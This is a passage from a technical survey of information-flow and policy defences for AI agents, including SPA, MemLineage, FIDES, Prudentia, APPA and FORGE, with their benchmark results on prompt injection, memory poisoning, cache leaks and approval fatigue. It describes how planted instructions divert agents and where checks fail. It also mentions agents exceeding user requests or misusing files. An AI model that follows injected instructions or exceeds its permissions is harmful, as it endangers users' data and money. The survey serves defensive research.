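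The descriptions also need protection if several people share a memory. A description such as "Plan for closing the Leeds office" reveals the secret without quoting the document, and SPA shows descriptions to the planner without their labels.

### What SPA's tests measured

The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. AgentDojo clears the agent's memory before each task, so they also split every task into two to five requests within one session. In this version, AgentDojo-MQ, the agent must reuse results from earlier requests, and the attacker plants text once, at the start. The attacker knows which tools the task requires.

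Every comparison was between versions of SPA. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Version | Tasks, single request | Attacks, single request | Tasks, several requests | Attacks, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored values, no flow control | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions, no flow control | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
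| Planner reads descriptions, flow control on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, in case an attacker wrote one. In that mode, SPA completed at most 14.1% of tasks, mainly because it often couldn't match the tools in the plan to real ones.

These results don't show how much flow control helps, because so few attacks succeeded without it. One passage says flow control cut attack success by 25 to 35 percentage points on three groups of tasks, but the table rules that out. Those figures may refer to completed tasks instead. The benchmark also counted two attacks as successful after SPA had rejected the plan, so even the 0.2% may be too high.

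Letting the planner read stored values barely increased the number of successful attacks. The researchers consider the attack they used a weak test of delayed injection, because it mostly targets tool results that the agent reads immediately. An attack designed to target memory could give a different result.

There is better evidence that an agent can reuse data without showing it to the planner. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow control and 89.9% with it. The rates drop to 80.1% and 73.4% if cases where nothing had been stored are counted as failures.

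### Different protection for the same memory

MemLineage and SPA would treat the assistant's stored summary quite differently.

| | MemLineage | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| What the planning model reads | the summary, with a trust marker | a description of the summary |
| Inputs that determine the summary's label | parents with enough estimated influence | every input to the step, and the conditions it depended on |
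| Private text sent to the wrong place | not covered | checked before the plan runs |
| Someone edits the stored label | the signature check fails | no equivalent check |

MemLineage suits an agent that has to reason with its memories, since the model can read them. SPA gives stronger protection against instructions hidden in a memory, but the agent has to plan without seeing the memory's contents. A developer could combine signed storage with SPA's checks, much as Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage.

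### AgentKernel's search for a looser label

Both systems label a stored result as a whole, and a long conversation can give everything saved from it a strict label. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents that labels each memory separately. In its example, a conversation contains a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public). The join for the whole conversation is untrusted and secret, so even the preference becomes hard to use.

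AgentKernel would instead:

1. divide the conversation into segments with known sources;
2. extract the facts worth remembering;
3. find the segments that support each fact;
4. search for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the fact, within a set tolerance;
5. keep every such label if there are several and none is less restrictive than another.

Suppose both the private email and the web page give a supplier's address. The address could be labelled trusted and secret, based on the email, or untrusted and public, based on the page. An agent could use the public label when publishing the address and the trusted label when sending a parcel there.

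Siddiqui and colleagues use a similar search for a single answer, but then have the model write the answer again from the smaller set of documents. AgentKernel's five steps don't include rewriting the memory, so an address labeled public could still contain private information from the email.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundaries between segments to get a label that is too loose. Joining the labels of the whole conversation avoids this risk. They rely on a backstop that limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach, but it can't distinguish a harmless message to a permitted address from one that mentions Leeds. They report no test of the search, so how often it would choose the wrong label is unknown.

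### Filtering a retrieval index

A retrieval index also needs labels, which the developer can attach to each document or each fragment. With one label per document, the planning document's restriction also covers the Leeds office's published address. Labels on each fragment could leave the address unrestricted, but someone has to decide which fragments are harmless. A fragment saying that the lease ends in March may reveal as much as the sentence about the closure. A reasonable default is for every fragment to inherit the document's label until a person has reviewed that fragment. The embeddings need the same protection, because anyone who can compare them with phrases of their choice can find out what the text is about.

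The developer also has to decide whether to apply the labels before or after a search. Suppose a search returns the five fragments closest to Marco's question, and he isn't allowed to read four of them. If the system filters after the search, he gets only one fragment and may infer that restricted material on the subject exists. If it filters before the search, he gets the five closest fragments he is allowed to read. This gives better answers and hides the existence of the restricted material, but the index needs current permissions for every fragment, which can slow down a large search.

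Filtering the results afterwards is safe only if it happens before the model reads them. Either way, the filter has to account for everyone who will see the answer, which Channel Agent in Teams does not do.

### A cached answer for a second user

At 10:00, Priya privately asks the assistant which offices will be open in April. The assistant reads the public list of offices and the restricted plan, answers "Bristol and Manchester", and saves the answer in a cache. Only Alex and Priya may read the answer, because only they may read both sources. At 10:05, Marco asks the same question.

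| How the cache finds an answer | What Marco receives |
|---|---|
| By the question | Priya's answer |
| By the question and the department, if both work in sales | Priya's answer |
| By the question and the person asking | a new answer: Bristol, Leeds and Manchester |
| By the question, followed by a check of the answer's readers | a new answer: Bristol, Leeds and Manchester |

Priya's answer leaks the closure by leaving Leeds out, so a program that scans for the word "Leeds" would miss the leak. Marco's new answer will soon be out of date, which is hard to avoid while the closure is secret.

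Including the person in the cache key prevents the leak, but it also stops Alex from reusing Priya's answer even though he is allowed to read it. Checking the answer's list of readers instead lets him reuse it. If the system checks the current list, this also handles changes in access better, because a key with Priya's name in it would still find her old answer after she lost access to the plan.

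Some caches also match questions with similar meanings. They need the same check, because Marco could receive Priya's answer without using her words.

### Revoked access and corrected labels

Suppose Alex changes jobs on Wednesday, and the company removes him from the plan's readers. If the assistant copied the names {Alex, Priya} onto the summary, he can still read it. If the summary's label points to the plan instead, the system can look up the plan's current readers each time and refuse him, though this can't undo what he has already read. A summary of several documents needs a pointer to each one, and only people on every document's list can read it. These lookups take time, and they fail once someone deletes a source, in which case refusing access is the safest response.

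Correcting a label requires more work. Suppose the company mistakenly labeled the plan as open to all staff on Monday and corrected the label on Tuesday. Pointers would apply the correction to the summary, but any copied labels in the index and the cache would still be wrong. The company would have to find everything that came from the plan and everyone who received it.

MemLineage's parent records help with this search. The system can start from the plan's entry and find every entry that lists it as a parent, then every entry that lists one of those. Because signatures cover the labels, someone with the right key would have to sign the corrected versions. SPA's saved descriptions identify the request that produced a result but not the stored results it drew on, so tracing those stored results would require the old plans.

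### Deleting a source and its summaries

If Priya deletes the plan, the assistant's summary survives unless something deletes it too. In MemLineage, deleting an entry adds a signed marker to the log with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion. The original log record stays, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. That record contains a hash instead of the text, so the company can keep the record and still erase the plan's contents.

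The marker covers one entry but not its descendants. The company could delete every descendant, but it would also lose memories that drew on ten other documents as well as the plan. It could instead have a model rewrite those memories from the remaining sources.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *MemSecBench* that agents often lose useful memories when they try to remove bad ones. In their introductory example, an attacker plants a payment instruction in a supplier's onboarding document and says that it applies only until 30 June. The agent remembers the payment details but not the date, so it treats the instruction as permanent and sends a July payment to the wrong account.

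The benchmark has 310 cases of poisoned memory and 24 agent configurations, which combine two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. After each successful poisoning, the researchers asked the agent in general terms to repair its memory, without naming the bad entry. On average, agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so while keeping every required good memory in only 56.1%.

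The result depended on the agent program as well as the memory system. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, one agent program repaired 93.3% of cases and the other repaired 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration and used a model to judge the outcomes. The judge agreed with two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between these two programs is large.

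MemSecBench tests recovery from poisoning, not confidentiality. An agent told exactly which document to forget might do better, especially if it could follow parent records. But the benchmark checks only the memory system, so an agent could pass by removing the Leeds sentence from memory even if a cached answer still contained it.

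## What enforcement costs in finished tasks and user approvals

When labels follow data into summaries, memories and caches, a policy engine may also block more work that the user wanted. Costa and colleagues measured this effect for FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, RTBAS and SPA.

### The AgentDojo test

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. In one, the agent has to read a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. AgentDojo also has 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker pursues by planting instructions in data the agent reads. Ordinary code checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both.

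The benchmark has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any injection task plants text in it. This made every email body untrusted, including those from coworkers. The rule also relied on advance knowledge of where the attacks would appear, which a developer never has.

The evaluation used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and tells the agent which ones to call. It paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting and averaged the results over five runs, mostly with GPT-4o.

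In these tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data from the planner's model, so the results don't show the full effect of keeping secrets from it. An agent that also hid confidential files would probably finish fewer tasks.

### Attacks stopped and tasks finished

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, which shows its model everything. FIDES without checks still let 21 succeed because its model could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With checks on, no injections succeeded against any planner.

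The researchers made these counts themselves after inspecting the attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. With checks on, AgentDojo still scored three attacks against FIDES and 20 against the basic planner as successful. In some of these cases, the agent had requested a forbidden call but the policy engine had blocked it.

The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

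| Setting | Tasks | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Unweighted average | | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Checks halved the basic planner's average task completion rate, and FIDES recovered about eight percentage points of that loss. Attacks narrow the gap between the unchecked basic planner and FIDES with checks, because planted instructions also divert an unprotected agent from its task. Under attack, the unchecked planner's average fell to 72%, while FIDES stayed at 50%.

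Checks did not reduce the number of travel tasks the basic planner finished. Many of these tasks use tools that are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as they reveal nothing confidential, and none of the travel tasks reveal confidential information. FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables.

### Why FIDES lost tasks

FIDES with checks scored 34 points lower than the basic planner without checks. About 24 of those points were already lost when FIDES ran without checks, so policies can't explain them. GPT-4o could use variables and the quarantined model correctly, but not consistently.

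Costa and colleagues went through the failures by hand and found these causes:

- **The policy worked as intended.** Many banking tasks depend on instructions in an untrusted file, so the policy engine blocks the payment once the agent has read it.
- **The agent read something it didn't need.** In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent listed all the channels anyway. This made the context untrusted for no benefit.
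- **The model mishandled variables.** It confused their names, for example, and passed the wrong one to a tool.

A stronger model should read less and confuse fewer names, but it can't make a stranger's file trustworthy. The results with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, fit this. Without checks, the basic planner completed an average of 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 78%, so hiding data now lowered the average by only six points. Adding checks lowered FIDES by another 17 points, to 61%, and the basic planner to 44%.

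Costa and colleagues estimated that under their policies, a perfect model should complete every data-independent task (one that a single plan can solve).

| Setting | FIDES with GPT-4o | FIDES with o1 | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 59.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 41.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 52.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 47.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

With o1, FIDES was already at or near this level in banking and Slack, so a better model could add little there unless the labels or policies changed. An agent can exceed the figure in the last column by also completing some data-dependent tasks, occasionally by luck.

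A planner that hid tool results and could never open them completed 43% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. GPT-4o completed tasks partly by guessing which hotels had good ratings, and it seems to have been quite lucky.

### Later tests

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a larger loss in completed tasks on AgentDojo. It describes FORGE, a system that records which events in an agent's run may depend on which others and checks each action against written rules. With only a defensive prompt, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. An information-flow policy reduced this to 33.2%. Under a different policy, based on the provenance of each action, the agent completed 62.5%, and successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

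The flow checks in *SPA* cut task completion from 53% to 29%. About half of all runs ended when a plan failed these checks, usually because it passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted arguments.

AgentDojo has become less useful for measuring security. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left it out because frontier models now resist its planted instructions even without an added defence. They also point out that its tasks usually end soon after the agent reads untrusted text, which leaves little work for a restrictive label to block.

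APPA's developers tested their system on two other benchmarks with three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One benchmark, Bench-Corp, has 20 multi-step office scenarios. APPA completed 87% to 91% of these runs, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. Two configurations of FIDES that the developers built with Microsoft's Agent Framework completed 36% to 46%, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded.

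This doesn't show that labels fail with newer models. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for all the systems, and their FIDES policies left out rules the scenarios depended on, such as those specifying the exact recipient of a document or the order of two steps. The corresponding author also has an address at a company, Archestra. Results were mixed on the other benchmark, AgentThreatBench, where DeepSeek with ordinary prompts completed 72.5% of tasks under the simpler FIDES configuration and 64.2% under APPA.

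### Counting approvals

Comparing a checked agent with an unchecked one leaves out the user's work of approving tool calls. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential calls, so an unchecked agent that completes 84% of tasks would in practice interrupt the user often. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent finishes without asking for approval, and how many approvals it needs for all the tasks it finishes. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, a 2025 model.

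| Planner | Completed with any number of approvals | Completed without approval | Approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels, asks when a check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, the successor to FIDES that gives its model the labels and policies, needed about one user approval for every eleven tasks it finished, compared with about three for every four tasks with the basic planner.

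The approval totals cover only the tasks an agent finished, so an agent can have a low total because it failed the difficult ones. With GPT-4o, for example, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals but finished 56% of tasks, while the basic planner finished 72%.

No people took part in the experiment. The researchers counted the calls that failed a check and assumed a user would approve them if the run succeeded. They also assumed the user would catch every attack that reached her. Both assumptions require her to read each request.

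### Why people stop reading

Microsoft says that constantly asking users for approval scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking. They cite research that predates agents, on security fatigue and on how clinicians respond to computer alerts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in that file. These reports can't show how often people approve a bad request, because they leave out the sessions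 in which nothing went wrong.

A high approval rate would also be hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they are tired or have a deadline, not because they trust it. A tool that learns from those approvals could wrongly treat them as preferences. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked.

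Sandboxing reduces how often an agent asks the user for approval. The agent runs in a restricted environment and needs no approval for actions that stay inside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox works only if it is configured correctly, and it doesn't control what the agent sends through permitted connections.

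Other tools let users write rules in advance or have a model review each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that a permission that made sense when the user granted it may not fit a later situation, and that automated reviewers in an earlier benchmark missed some cases in which an agent exceeded an ambiguous request.

### What a useful prompt shows

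Labels can reduce the number of prompts and improve the ones that remain. Microsoft suggests that a prompt should show where untrusted data came from, or which data would reach new people and who they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* adds the effect of an action, not just the command, and *Let the Agent Do It?* adds whether the user could undo it. For the sales figures that Alex's agent wants to send to Marco, a prompt might read:

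```
Send this email to Marco?
New to Marco:  quarterly sales figures, from Priya's email
Why we ask:    Marco is not a permitted reader of that email
Influenced by: text from Marco's email
Undo:          not possible once sent
[Read the full message]   [Send once]   [Don't send]
```

Alex can answer this without knowing what a lattice is. "Allow send_email?" would leave him to work out the problem himself. (If Priya controls the figures, the request should go to her as well.)

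Ordinary code has to write the approval prompt from the labels and the actual tool call, because a planted instruction could lead the model to make the request sound harmless. An attacker may still influence a subject line or file name that appears in the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work, and Microsoft acknowledges that Agent Framework's current approvals are coarse.

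APPA applies each user approval to one exact call, including its arguments, and leaves the labels unchanged. If the agent changes the recipient or the text, it has to ask the user again. This is safer than "always allow", but it can mean more prompts.

Approval prompts can't solve every problem with human judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that users misunderstand permission requests and that administrators write overly permissive policies. It lists such human weaknesses as a factor in two of the eleven real attacks it covers.

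### Model calls, delay and setup

Comparing labels takes almost no time. In FORGE's tests on customer-service tasks, the median policy check took less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from extra work by the model, such as querying a quarantined model or looking for another way to do the task after a block. In a small FORGE test with five trials per configuration, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. On AgentDojo, FORGE's provenance policy added about 6% to the median running time.

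Kolluri and colleagues estimated the costs of the different planners. These are averages over AgentDojo's four settings:

| Planner | Turns per task, o4-mini | Cost per task, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic with labels | 4.5 | 0.7 cents |
| FIDES | 5.7 | 2.2 cents |
| Prudentia | 9.6 | 4.7 cents |

Prudentia costs six times as much as the basic planner, but the difference is four cents. Saving the user even one interruption is probably worth more than that. The extra turns may matter more than the extra money to someone waiting for an answer. The researchers had not tried to make Prudentia efficient, and they suggest that it could plan while other tools run.

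Setting up labels takes human work. Microsoft's gateway, for example, needs code and policies for each tool. But policies can be reused across tools. Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three generic policies, because a rule such as "don't act on untrusted text" applies to both deleting an email and transferring money.

Business rules are harder to reuse. FORGE's developers had to translate hundreds of lines of written rules about refunds, baggage and similar matters into formal policies for an airline and a retailer in a customer-service benchmark. Enforcement raised average success on the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each task required following the rules, so blocking a forbidden refund gave the agent a chance to correct itself. A flow policy doesn't offer this benefit when it forbids the call the user wanted.

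APPA lets developers spread the labelling work over time. Data from an unlabelled tool gets the label "unknown" and can move through the agent until it reaches a sink whose policy depends on the missing label. APPA then runs a developer-approved procedure to assign the label, or blocks the call if no such procedure exists. Developers can start with the tools that feed sensitive sinks. A forgotten label causes a visible failure at such a sink, whereas under Agent Framework's defaults it can let a password leak.

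### Finer labels

Finer labels can help an agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail when similar-looking data comes from sources with different levels of trust. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a link to reset her TechServices password. Her mailbox has an email from support@techservices.com and another from an AOL address with a similar name. FIDES labelled both email bodies untrusted, so its planner couldn't determine which link to return. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. A system could use this to give the genuine email a more trusted label, and the planner could then look for a link with that label.

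Someone has to justify every such distinction, and a mistake can let an attack through. RTBAS relies on estimates instead of extra labels.

In its post about Agent Framework, Microsoft also mentions letting a label expire when the agent condenses its conversation. This would be safe only if nothing derived from the labelled text remained, including summaries.

### Planners that know the policy

Before Prudentia's model opens a variable, it has to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. This requirement is meant to prevent the needless reading that caused FIDES to fail tasks.

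With GPT-5, Prudentia finished 73% of tasks without approval, compared with 57% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished only 43%, compared with 50% for FIDES. Prudentia's added instructions seem to help only models that can follow them.

Fewer approvals don't always mean less risk. Kolluri and colleagues reproduce a run in which the user asks for a summary of her appointments and the TechServices link. Prudentia's model reasons that neither request needs a consequential call, so it opens the calendar descriptions and the email without asking for endorsement, and the run finishes with no approvals. But the benchmark can plant an instruction in one of those descriptions, and a model that followed it might show her the link from the AOL address instead. Nothing would stop this, because the policies don't cover text the agent shows the user.

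### Separate contexts

An agent can also read untrusted data in a separate context, so that the label doesn't affect the rest of its work. ELBA's subagents do this, and APPA lets an ordinary agent create such a context when it needs one:

1. The agent decides to read a public issue tracker. It starts a branch and fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as a ticket number, a severity and a component.
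2. The branch receives a copy of the conversation and its current label. Starting with a clean label would let it send out secrets the agent had already read.
3. The branch reads the page, and only the branch's label becomes more restrictive.
4. The branch returns the three fields. APPA checks their form and discards the rest of the branch's conversation.

If the developer has decided to accept these fields as trusted, the agent can then update an internal database. That decision is an endorsement, and an attacker could still get a minor bug marked as severe. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

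On Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, Kravchenko and colleagues found that APPA completed 88% of runs with branches and 56.5% without them. When they instead removed the suggestions APPA gives the agent after a block, completion fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so both features improved completion without weakening protection in these tests.

People can do something similar by starting a new conversation, as A could to move her dentist appointment. This works only for tasks that don't need anything the agent has already read.

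### Does strict control make agents useless?

Benchmark results can be used to argue that enforcement makes agents too unreliable for work such as handling a company's correspondence. A basic planner with checks completed one in five Slack tasks, and an agent under FORGE's information-flow policy finished only a third of AgentDojo's tasks.

The usual reply is that many tasks never involve both private data and an outside recipient. Microsoft says that an agent working only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without asking for approval. AgentDojo's travel tasks support this, since the basic planner completed as many with checks as without.

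Another benchmark, WASP, tests agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Kolluri and colleagues ran it with four models. Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between one and four per task. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks with every model, because it hid the planted instructions that distracted the basic agent. But the user tasks consisted only of posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on text from a stranger.

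The reply is convincing for confidentiality but less so for integrity. AgentDojo's banking tasks failed because the agent had to act on a file that someone else might have changed, and separating private data from outsiders doesn't prevent that. An accounts clerk's assistant that handles invoices from strangers would face this problem constantly. The options there are to trust some senders, ask a person or accept the risk.

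The benchmarks also can't show what share of real office work would run into a check, because their designers chose tasks that give an attacker an opening. A company can measure that share by running Agent Framework in its trial mode. If almost no calls would fail, strict control would disrupt little work. If most failures come from a few kinds of task, finer labels or separate contexts for those tasks may be enough. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calling when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted place, or when the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer.
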